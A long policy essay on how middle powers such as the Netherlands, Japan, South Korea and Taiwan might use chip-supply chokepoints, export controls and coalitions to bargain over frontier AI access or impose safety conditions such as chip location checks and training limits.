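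Japan's JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea make it easier to estimate how long replacing Japanese materials would take. South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). One South Korean company said it could mass-produce very pure hydrogen fluoride after about six months. A South Korean photoresist for EUV machines took about two and a half years to pass Samsung's tests, and Japanese suppliers kept most of that market.

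### How American law reaches Dutch machines

The US Commerce Department can apply the foreign direct product rule even to a product that contains no American parts, provided it was made with American technology or software. Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* cites *The Economist*'s explanation that the rule reaches almost every chip factory in the world because nearly all of them use American tools that are hard to replace.

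A separate "de minimis" rule covers foreign products that contain controlled American parts. It normally applies only when those parts exceed a set share of the product's value, often 25%. The Commerce Department can lower the share to zero, so that a single controlled American part brings the product under the rule.

ASML is exposed to both rules. Its subsidiaries make the EUV light source in San Diego and wafer-inspection tools in San Jose, and its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. It also makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which funded early research. After Congress cut that funding in 1996, Intel organised a consortium to continue the work. ASML's EUV group merged with the consortium in 1999, while tensions between the United States and Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001, ASML bought the leading American lithography company.

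Foreign companies can respond to American rules by designing out American parts. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) gives the example of "ITAR-free" satellites, which European manufacturers marketed as containing no parts subject to US arms-export rules. Using such rules therefore risks costing Washington some of its leverage. But ASML would need years to replace its American light source, and the foreign direct product rule could still apply if American technology went into the replacement.

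### The US–Dutch negotiations of 2022–2024

Washington had already persuaded the Netherlands to restrict ASML once. After US and Dutch officials met in late 2018 and January 2019, the Dutch prime minister agreed not to renew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China. ASML had not yet delivered any there, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*.

The negotiations that began in 2022 concerned deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines, an older type that uses 193-nanometre light. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing the same layer several times.

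Dylan, a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about these negotiations. He classified their answers on whether the Netherlands would have acted without American pressure, what gave it influence, and why Washington did not use the foreign direct product rule sooner. ASML is such a strong chokepoint that if it gave the Dutch no leverage, weaker chokepoints probably would not help their owners either.

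The controls distinguished between machines by overlay, a measure of how accurately a machine lines up each new circuit pattern with the one beneath it. A lower figure means a more precise machine.

| Date | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts 11 types of American-made chip tools | Adopts no matching controls |
| January 2023 | Reaches an unpublished deal with the Dutch | Agrees to limit DUV immersion sales to China |
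| June 2023 | Waits for the Dutch rules | Requires licences for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less |
| October 2023 | Uses a zero de minimis threshold to claim control of machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres if they are going to advanced Chinese factories | Keeps these machines outside its own controls |
| January 2024 | Has pressed the Dutch over ASML's Chinese sales | Revokes licences for two of the most precise models |
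| September 2024 | No longer requires its own licences for the machines the Dutch now cover | Requires licences for machines between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres |
| December 2024 | Uses the foreign direct product rule to control ASML machines re-exported from third countries | Keeps its own licensing system |

ASML sold far more to China as these rules tightened. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%. Dutch licences issued in September 2023 allowed shipments to continue until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

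The Netherlands appears to have had some leverage. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, which US officials called a "down payment" meant to win Dutch support. The Dutch then had months to write their rules while ASML kept selling. The American rule of October 2023 also helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that Washington had forced it to act.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Dylan argues that Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chip production. The delay was not a later concession, because the two governments had agreed the timetable in January 2023. When Washington learned how many machines ASML was shipping, it objected and the Dutch revoked the licences.

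van Veen (2024), in *Small state influence in high stakes games*, lists foot-dragging and incomplete implementation among the ways small states can influence great ones. The 2023 sales fit that description, but they do not seem to have been a government strategy. Dylan reports that their scale surprised the Dutch government and that Prime Minister Mark Rutte reprimanded ASML's chief executive.

American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They waited mainly because the Biden administration wanted to cooperate with allies. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

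The study is a blog post previewing a forthcoming paper. Its single author spent a few weeks on the research and does not say how many people took part, so the number is probably small. Former officials may also be reluctant to admit that a small ally could deter them. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* warned in 2023 that the Dutch might never publish some changes, such as a stricter licensing policy, which makes the officials' account harder to check.

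The Dutch also were not bargaining for access to AI models, and they never threatened to withhold machines from the United States. The interviews suggest that American officials did not expect such a threat, but cannot show what would have happened if the Dutch had made one.

### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions:

1. **No easy substitute.** The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power controls.
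2. **Favourable costs.** A cut-off would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. **Endurance.** The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for long enough to matter.

Whether the condition on costs is met depends on whether one measures them in dollars or as a share of output. If a Dutch cut-off cost the United States $200 billion and the Netherlands $50 billion (both figures are invented), the United States would lose four times as much money. But its economy was about 23 times as large as the Dutch one in 2020. It would lose about 1% of its output and the Netherlands more than 5%, so the Dutch would probably give in first.

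**The Netherlands** has no close competitor in EUV machines. But a halt to new machines would take time to hurt the United States, because factories could keep using the ones they have, at least until they needed parts or repairs. The immediate damage would fall on ASML and its customers in Taiwan and South Korea. The blogger guywj adds in *The Limits of Leverage* that ASML stays ahead partly by working closely with a few large customers, so losing one would weaken its technology as well as its sales. Washington could also stop the supply of light sources for the machines or use trade, finance and military ties to pressure the Dutch.

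The Bond University commentary *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that the United States does not control the most important source of leverage in the contest with China. That is true of the finished chip-making machines, but the Dutch cannot build them without American parts. Either country can therefore stop production, though the Netherlands would suffer more from a long stoppage.

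Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips, because without TSMC, Nvidia would have almost no new AI chips to sell. But North American customers provided about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and Taiwan relies on the United States for most of its weapons and for any hope of outside help against a Chinese attack. If Taiwan withheld chips, it could lose the protection it needs to survive. Washington is also reducing its dependence on the island. In January 2026, Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in the United States as part of a deal that lowered American tariffs.

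Taiwan can still refuse some demands. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Taiwan and the United States each make half of the chips America needs, and Taiwan's vice-premier rejected the idea. Washington would struggle to punish such a refusal without damaging its own chip supply. Refusing also hurts Taiwan less than cutting off chip supplies would, because TSMC keeps selling.

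**South Korea** is easier to replace in high-bandwidth memory because Micron could supply some of the American market, but a cut-off would still slow AI chip production considerably for several years. Washington could retaliate in several ways, however. Memory chips are among South Korea's largest exports, American troops help defend the country against North Korea, and Washington decides each year whether Samsung and SK Hynix may send equipment to their Chinese factories.

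Japan comes closest to being able to restrict exports with little harm to itself. Photoresist is cheap compared with the chips it helps to make, so Japan could disrupt a lot of production while giving up few sales. Chipmakers also cannot stockpile it for long, because it deteriorates within months. But Japan depends on American military protection and on selling cars to the United States. Its 2019 restrictions on South Korea also failed to stop chip production there and led South Korea to develop alternatives.

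Each of the four countries controls something that would take the United States years to replace in full, but none could withstand sustained American retaliation. They have more leverage over countries that cannot retaliate as strongly, and over China when the United States supports them.

### Threats that states carried out in 2025

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block or reverse major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It said it feared that Nexperia's technology and production could leave Europe. The state did not take ownership, although Tom's Hardware calls the move a seizure. A Dutch court separately suspended the company's Chinese chief executive.

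China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, mainly for cars, and packages about 70% of them in China. Carmakers could not quickly approve replacements, and Honda soon cut production in North America. Beijing began allowing exports again after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

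Nexperia's ordinary car chips gave China more immediate leverage than ASML had given the Dutch, because carmakers had no ready substitute and China could bear the lost exports. The case is less clear-cut because Washington helped settle the Dutch-Chinese dispute through the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Netherlands described the suspension of its order on Nexperia as a gesture of goodwill after constructive talks with China.

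Taiwan tried a smaller restriction that September. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it to leave Pretoria, the capital. On 23 September Taiwan announced that exporters would need permission to send 47 kinds of product, including chips, to South Africa. Two days later it suspended the plan because South Africa had asked for talks. The restrictions never took effect, and South Africa had not restored the office's status. The threat had led only to talks, even though South Africa is a much weaker country than the United States.

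China's controls on rare earths are the clearest example of export controls giving a country leverage. In April 2025, after large American tariff increases, Beijing required export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week in May. That summer China agreed to speed up licences, and the United States lifted recent export restrictions on goods such as chip-design software.

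In October China announced much broader controls, some of which would have applied to goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. When he met Xi on 30 October, China agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a rule extending its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist.

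China met all three of Dylan's conditions. New mines and refineries take years to build, rare-earth exports earn China relatively little, and its economy could withstand American tariffs while the talks continued. No middle power could withstand that pressure for as long. The case suggests that a state can change American policy by controlling a chokepoint, but mainly if it does not depend on the United States for its security.

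### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would put more pressure on the Netherlands and Japan. Lawmakers introduced it in both houses in April 2026. Its Senate sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying chip-making tools that they cannot build themselves, according to the office of Senator Pete Ricketts (*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act*, 2026).

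The original bill would have banned sales of DUV immersion machines to all of China and tightened restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to their companies' tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

The bill also targeted maintenance. American toolmakers may not service equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap. It adds that once the restrictions were law, no future president could lift them alone, so the White House would have less to offer the Dutch in later negotiations.

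On 3 December 2026, the bill's supporters got approval from the last committee chairman they needed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The latest version would require ASML and other companies to get American permission to service restricted tools, instead of banning the work. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies. In early December, Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the measure could become law.

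The Dutch have a lot at stake. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. China could also retaliate by restricting raw materials.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he would raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit on 14–15 December. He argued that cutting ASML off from too much of the world market would only encourage Chinese innovation, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. His trade minister said the Netherlands would "not be told what to do" and Europe was considering countermeasures.

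Jetten's argument might persuade Washington, but it does not involve withholding anything from the United States. Dutch pressure could have softened the rule on maintenance, though Eastland calls the change only a small win for toolmakers and does not credit any government. Dylan's conclusion will look stronger if Congress passes the act and Europe does nothing, and weaker if European countermeasures lead Washington to exempt ASML.

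### Pooling the chokepoints

If no middle power can withstand American retaliation alone, several might together. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj accepts that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage but argues that middle powers have never seriously tried to bargain as a group. The post takes its list of members from an article Judith Dada wrote in *The Economist* after the June cut-off. The Netherlands would contribute lithography, South Korea memory, Japan chip-making equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. Together they would demand access to American frontier models.

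Pooling would add less to the damage than the length of this list suggests, because an AI chip needs both a printed processor and memory, and a long halt in the supply of either would already stop production. The main benefit is that members could share the burden of retaliation.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that Washington could inflict a total of 100 units of economic harm before its own losses became too great, and each ally could tolerate 30. One ally would face all 100 and give in. Five allies would face 20 each, and four would face 25. If two of the five left, the remaining three would face about 33 each and the group would collapse. Washington would therefore need to win over only two members, for example by offering them guaranteed access to models or lower tariffs. Each member would also have a reason to leave early, because Washington would stop making generous offers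 once it had won over enough of them.

Military protection does not divide in this way. The United States could threaten to reduce its support for Japan and South Korea at the same time, and threatening one would not make the other safer.

guywj acknowledges that Washington could pick off members one by one, but points out that a joint frontier project would have the same weakness and cost about $500 billion. A bargaining group would be a cheaper first attempt, and its members could build on it later. However, a failed threat has costs too. guywj's earlier post compares using a chokepoint to a bee sting, because customers start looking for substitutes and the threat may not work again.

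EU members' interests also differ. Van Veen suggests that ASML increases Dutch power but makes it harder for the Netherlands to act with its neighbours, since other EU countries have no comparable company and may not want to anger China for the Netherlands' sake. Jetten says he is working with the European Commission, France and Germany on the MATCH Act, and their response will be an early sign of whether they would take that risk.

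Yadav and Advani propose another form of pooling, in which Japan, South Korea, the UAE and India would develop a rival to ASML's EUV machine. Japan would supply materials, South Korea would test and manufacture at scale, the UAE would pay for the project, which would last about a decade, and India would provide engineers. The four countries would depend less on ASML, but the plan would directly weaken the Dutch, and a group that included them would lose its strongest bargaining asset.

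Before making any demands, members could make a narrower agreement to compensate any country that Washington punished. This would reduce the reward for leaving and show whether governments were willing to pay for one another's losses. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have all signed the Pax Silica declaration, so even this agreement could bring them into conflict with Washington if the State Department sends its draft letter against "duplicative initiatives".

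## Using chip supply to impose safety conditions

In most of the bargains discussed so far, a country offers or withholds chips, chip-making tools or data-centre sites to keep access to frontier models. It could also use those supplies to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, for example by demanding outside tests or a limit on training.

The aims of gaining access to AI and making it safer can conflict. A country seeking access benefits when the leading companies build better models, while one that fears those models may want the companies to slow down. Forethought suggests threatening to send chips to China as a way to win access. This threat would be a poor way to make AI safer, because carrying it out would help China race.

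### Conditions suppliers could attach

Suppliers could demand anything from accident reports to a complete halt. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes most of the checks in the table below. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. He recommends these checks to governments that want to keep the option of restraining AI. Using chip supplies to demand them would go further than his recommendation.

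| Condition | What the AI power would do | How suppliers could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Report accidents, dangerous capabilities and chip stockpiles | Compare the reports with whistleblowers' accounts | Companies can hide what no outsider saw |
| Outside evaluation | Let foreign testers or resident inspectors examine models | Inspectors test the models themselves | Companies may use a model internally before showing it to anyone |
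| Chip location checks | Fit new chips with a tamper-resistant way to prove where they are | Compare locations with a register of approved sites | Older chips lack the mechanism |
| Training limit | Keep every training run below a set number of operations | Monitor what chips do in registered data centres | Better algorithms can make smaller runs dangerous |
| Halt | Stop training more capable general-purpose models and restrict research | Inspect data centres and interview researchers | Secret sites and projects may continue |

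A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Barnett wants chips to stop working if their location cannot be verified. Such checks might catch smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with smuggling.

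To enforce a training limit, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Satellite images and power records can reveal a large data centre, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. But images and power records cannot reliably distinguish training from everyday use. Barnett proposes moving all large clusters into registered data centres and monitoring the chips there. The monitoring technology is still a prototype, and it would have to withstand tampering by a government. If it failed, inspectors could confirm that the chips had no power, but that would also prevent their use for ordinary work.

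A country might also train a model across several small or hidden sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore favours tracking chips from the factory over watching data-centre construction alone. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips fairly easily. Finding chips already sold would be much harder.

Any limit would have to take effect before a company trained a dangerous model because, as Barnett points out, nobody can yet verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. He cites the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under the START nuclear treaties as evidence that rivals can agree to intrusive checks, though he doubts that today's leaders would.

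### How soon a cut-off would bite

Withholding chips or chipmaking tools limits future compute but does not shut down what is already installed. Its effect therefore depends on how quickly total compute would otherwise have grown.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI reported in November that capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which suggests a total equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

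Suppose the total also grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, doubling roughly every nine months. If it is 100 when suppliers act, it would normally be 100 × 2.5<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The table shows what would happen if the whole world lost each kind of supply. The delays are rough assumptions.

| Supplies withheld | Assumed effect on new chips | Total after one year | Total after two years | Time until total is half its normal level |
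|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Growth continues | 250 | 625 | – |
| Finished chips | Arrivals stop after three months | 126 | 126 | 12 months |
| Memory or materials | Arrivals stop after six months | 158 | 158 | 15 months |
| Servicing of tools | Arrivals grow for six months, then fall by a fifth each quarter | 205 | 254 | 21 months |
| New tools | Arrivals grow for a year, then stay level | 250 | 455 | 33 months |

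Cutting off finished chips would have a large effect within a year, while withholding new lithography machines might take nearly three years to do the same. That delay could be even longer, because factories can make better chips with the machines they already have. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% while their combined computing power doubled.

Location checks on new chips would spread quickly, so suppliers that wanted only this condition would not have to wait for older chips to wear out. If growth continued at the same rate, chips sold in the first year would make up 60% of the total by the end of that year. After two years, 84% of all chips would have location checks.

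A halt would be much harder to impose through supply. Epoch AI puts the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If each H100 equivalent sustained 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about eight days and complete one ten times as large in under three months. AI hardware also generally lasts several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

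The leading developers could also keep growing by taking over chips that others use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind, one of the two largest users, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at most about 17% of the world total. A developer with 10% of the total could triple its computing power without any new chips if it outbid other users. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace tripling would take nine or ten months.

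Better algorithms would offset part of the loss too. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the 126 units left a year after a chip cut-off would do as much as 378 units could at the start. Without the cut-off, the figure would be 750. Algorithmic research uses chips, so a shortage would probably slow it, but a cut-off without limits on research would still allow considerable progress.

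### The proposed middle-power agreement

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes a detailed plan for applying this kind of pressure. Middle powers would act together, without waiting for either superpower to agree, rather than take the Vassal's Wager of allying with one superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty.

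The plan relies on a separate set of inspection rules, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would require monitoring of training runs above one threshold, ban those above another and restrict some research. MIRI wrote it as an agreement between the United States and China. The middle-power plan is meant to pressure countries into accepting such rules.

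Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The plan cites the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation as precedents. It also sets red lines, which are kinds of AI research that no country may carry out, and a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation.

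All members would impose each penalty at the same time. A country considering dangerous research would know what to expect, and the members would share any retaliation, which might otherwise fall on whichever one acted first.

The most contested clause would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right to use force in self-defence. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend it to imminent attacks, but training a model is not an attack, and any harm might be years away. An agreement among members also cannot remove a non-member's protection under the Charter. MIRI's draft also allows force, but only as a last resort and subject to review.

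### Which coalitions meet the thresholds

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. These thresholds are meant to keep the first signatories from facing retaliation while the group is still too small to exert much pressure.

The shares below use approximate 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates. A fifth of the world's population is about 1.65 billion people.

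| Coalition | Share of GDP | Share of population | Meets both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 11% | 4% | No |
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same rich democracies and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The same rich democracies, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
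| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |

The rich democracies pass the GDP threshold easily but have less than half the required population. India alone would make up the difference, but it belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, so if it joined, it could lose a relationship with Washington that it has just strengthened. Without India, the rich democracies would need several other populous countries. Three of the four in the table (Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil) are founding members of China's WAICO.

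Passing the thresholds would not guarantee control of chip supply. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force alone, and it would then cover ASML and Zeiss but not TSMC's processors or South Korea's memory. They could withhold new tools and servicing, but the timing table suggests this would take about two to three years to reduce the world's compute to half its normal level. A separate threshold for the share of chip production that members control would measure their leverage better.

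### Costs, substitutes and retaliation

The plan depends on members accepting large losses. They would restrict their own use of the American models that other strategies aim to secure, and they would face retaliation that no single chip supplier seems able to withstand. China could retaliate too. RUSI's *Limits of Economic Deterrence in the US-China Tech Competition* describes how China responded to American measures with tariffs of 10–15% on some goods, investigations of US technology companies and tighter controls on critical minerals.

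Europe's record makes this kind of sacrifice look unlikely. ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* finds that Europe has significant leverage over China in trade, technology and infrastructure but no strategy for using it, even though Chinese pressure threatens European industry. A dispute over AI safety would offer a less immediate reward than protecting that industry.

Much more money is also at stake than in earlier arms-control agreements. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a treaty author very roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. The same author points out that another difference favours a treaty, because a nuclear weapon can give its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody controls would also destroy the country that built it.

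Supporters of the middle-power plan accept that Washington could tempt members to leave one at a time. They suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but rely mostly on members believing that even the best outcome of superintelligence would end their independence, since a government that believed this would be hard to bribe. Few governments seem to believe it yet.

The assumption that the superpowers could not quickly replace the lost supplies is stronger. Replacing most of TSMC's output would probably take at least five years, while a cut-off of finished chips could reduce compute to half its normal level within a year. But the coalition would need Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its defence, and the superpowers could keep using installed chips for research in the meantime.

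An embargo might also push the United States to build a complete chip industry at home sooner. The allies would then lose their leverage, and inspectors would have more sites to monitor. Barnett calls the concentration of chip-making a "governance asset" because inspectors have few factories to watch. For these reasons, a threat to cut off supply may be worth more if suppliers never carry it out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes export controls as valuable partly because they preserve the option of using chip supply for other purposes later.

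War is a more serious risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that fear of an American decisive strategic advantage could tempt adversaries into preventive conflict. The self-defence clause would give them a legal justification for it. A superpower that expected sabotage could also hide its data centres or defend them more heavily.

The plan's supporters concede that even economic isolation could fail, because leaders who thought superintelligence was near might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. Supporters hope sanctions would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers strengthened their military deterrents. Middle powers would therefore have to act early, before the danger was obvious enough to persuade most governments.

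### Whether a superpower would join

According to the plan, the coalition would become more attractive as it grows, because outsiders would lose more trade. Either superpower could then badly weaken the other by joining, so both might prefer cooperation to being the last one outside.

China appears more likely to join first, because a limit would stop the United States from extending its lead. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei would also continue to make some chips if allies cut off both countries. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total for the five largest suppliers.

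These advantages could make American officials less willing to accept the coalition, since they might see it as a Chinese attempt to slow the United States down. China would also have to admit foreign inspectors and accept the same limits. It might prefer to stay outside, let the coalition restrict American companies, and use the time to catch up. To prevent this, members would have to enforce the rules against both countries from the start, at the risk of retaliation from both.

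### Leicht's case for national preparedness

Leicht calls the Conjecture and ControlAI paper "admirably honest" about what stopping superintelligence from outside would require, but argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the plan is infeasible because it offers no way to back out and gives each member a large incentive to defect. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal".

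His objection extends to milder efforts. The EU's AI Act is the best-known attempt to influence foreign developers through domestic law, but he doubts the EU will enforce it strictly once it becomes burdensome, because companies can ask Washington for help. He thinks such rules work best when technical officials can introduce them quietly, as they did with Europe's data-protection law, and that AI now attracts too much political attention for that. He is just as sceptical of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which seeks an international agreement on unacceptable AI risks, because the UN cannot enforce such an agreement against a major power.

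Leicht also thinks these campaigns do harm. Opponents in the United States can use them to dismiss safety proposals as European or internationalist, and middle-power governments may stop listening to advocates who ask them to use their limited leverage for the benefit of the rest of the world. He also criticises safety groups for hesitating to support European data centres and models out of concern that these might add another competitor to the race.

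Leicht wants those groups to help middle powers prepare for AI that they cannot stop. Governments could fund defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, using the money and political support now available for rearmament. They also need plans for a severe economic loss. If American AI replaced many of a country's workers, the income might go to companies that its government could not easily tax. Better preparation could also make conflict less likely, since a desperate government might try to halt AI development by force or by cutting off chips. He adds that middle powers might eventually influence AI development, but only once they have become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

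Franklin (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice, arguing that winning the race would not make the United States safe because China would probably keep developing AI, and more recklessly, to catch up. Europe's quarrels with Washington, including the one over Greenland, give European governments a chance to win China's trust. They could begin with procedures for reporting and responding to AI incidents, and require any company operating in their territory to disclose its safety practices. If China accepted common rules, an American administration after 2028 might join too.

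Franklin admits that this relies on "a heavy dose of hope". Franklin cites China's new AI safety association and its global action plan as evidence of interest, but neither commits Beijing to foreign inspection. The proposed disclosure rules would also face the American pressure that Leicht expects to weaken the EU's law. But Franklin's milder measures would cost far less than an embargo, and a government could abandon them without risking its chip industry.

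Some of these measures would also serve Leicht's purpose. A right to test models such as Mythos 5.1 before their release would help Britain protect its power companies and hospitals, even if the tests never changed how Anthropic trained its next model. Incident reports would also help. A training limit or a halt is harder to justify as national preparedness unless a government already believes that superintelligence threatens its country's survival.

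## The case for a joint frontier project

Middle powers could also build a frontier model themselves instead of bargaining over what American and Chinese companies build. Supporters of this idea want a joint project because no single middle power could pay for one. Their argument has three premises:

1. Frontier AI gives those who control it a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. Other countries cannot count on access to American frontier models.
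3. No cheaper strategy would end their dependence.

If all three premises are true, middle powers that want to stay independent must build a frontier model together. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) set out the fullest version of this argument days after the June cut-off began. Leicht still prefers trading data-centre sites for access, and he says critics like himself accept the logic but dispute the premises.

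Brookings doubts that owning a frontier model is worth the price, because Chinese open-weight models are nearly as good and cost very little. guywj adds that AI may split into specialised models and hardware, which would make a huge bet on one general model a mistake. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* points out that Britain and Canada have struggled to put the AI they already have to practical use, a problem that a better model would not fix by itself.

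Leicht mainly questions whether American access is as unreliable as the argument assumes. The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* (2026) reports that in early June Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited Anthropic's decision to give his government access to Mythos as an example of good relations with American companies. Four days after that report, Washington barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. The G7 then discussed restoring access for trusted partners, so the episode partly supports both sides.

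Other critics think there is a cheaper route to independence. guywj proposes first pooling the allies' chip-making chokepoints to bargain for access, and some researchers hope that a new technical approach will make large training runs unnecessary. Leicht calls anything short of using proven methods to compete "sovereignty theatre".

The argument also depends on a coalition being able to build a frontier model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that this is feasible if countries pool their computing power, researchers and data. Forethought thinks they would struggle to catch up.

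### Leicht's Moonshot

Leicht wants a group of liberal democracies that is rich enough to pay for the project and united enough to resist American pressure. He expects some of the most useful candidates to stay out at first because they still value their own relationships with Washington.

| Country or bloc | What it would bring | Likely role at the start |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Public money and a large industrial base | Founder |
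| Canada | Researchers and data-centre sites | Founder |
| Australia | Data-centre sites | Founder |
| Britain | Researchers and a capable government | Invited to join later |
| Japan and South Korea | Money and positions in the chip supply chain | Invited to join later |
| Norway | Data-centre sites | Partner |

He would also offer cooperation to Switzerland and New Zealand. Taiwan would be valuable, but he thinks its membership is barely realistic.

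In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that the project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, though he called this a very general guess. It would hire leading engineers away from American companies with high pay. Those engineers would expect to use AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, and the best of these agents are American. The project would therefore have to buy access to them early, train its own coding model as soon as possible, and use that model to speed up the rest of its work.

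The laboratory would operate like a private company and copy how existing frontier developers work. Each government would appoint one representative, whom Leicht calls a "czar", with enough technical knowledge to translate between politicians and engineers. Ministers would give the laboratory instructions only through these representatives and would otherwise leave it alone.

Members would pay on the first day and could never get their money back. The essay suggests that they also commit most of the researchers and infrastructure access in advance. These commitments are meant to stop Washington from breaking up the coalition by offering one member a better deal.

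Leicht says readers can treat the essay as a plan or as a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which the project's requirements show why it will never happen. He told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect it to happen but would support it if governments really wanted it and Washington blocked deals that traded data centres for access.

### Whether $500 billion is affordable

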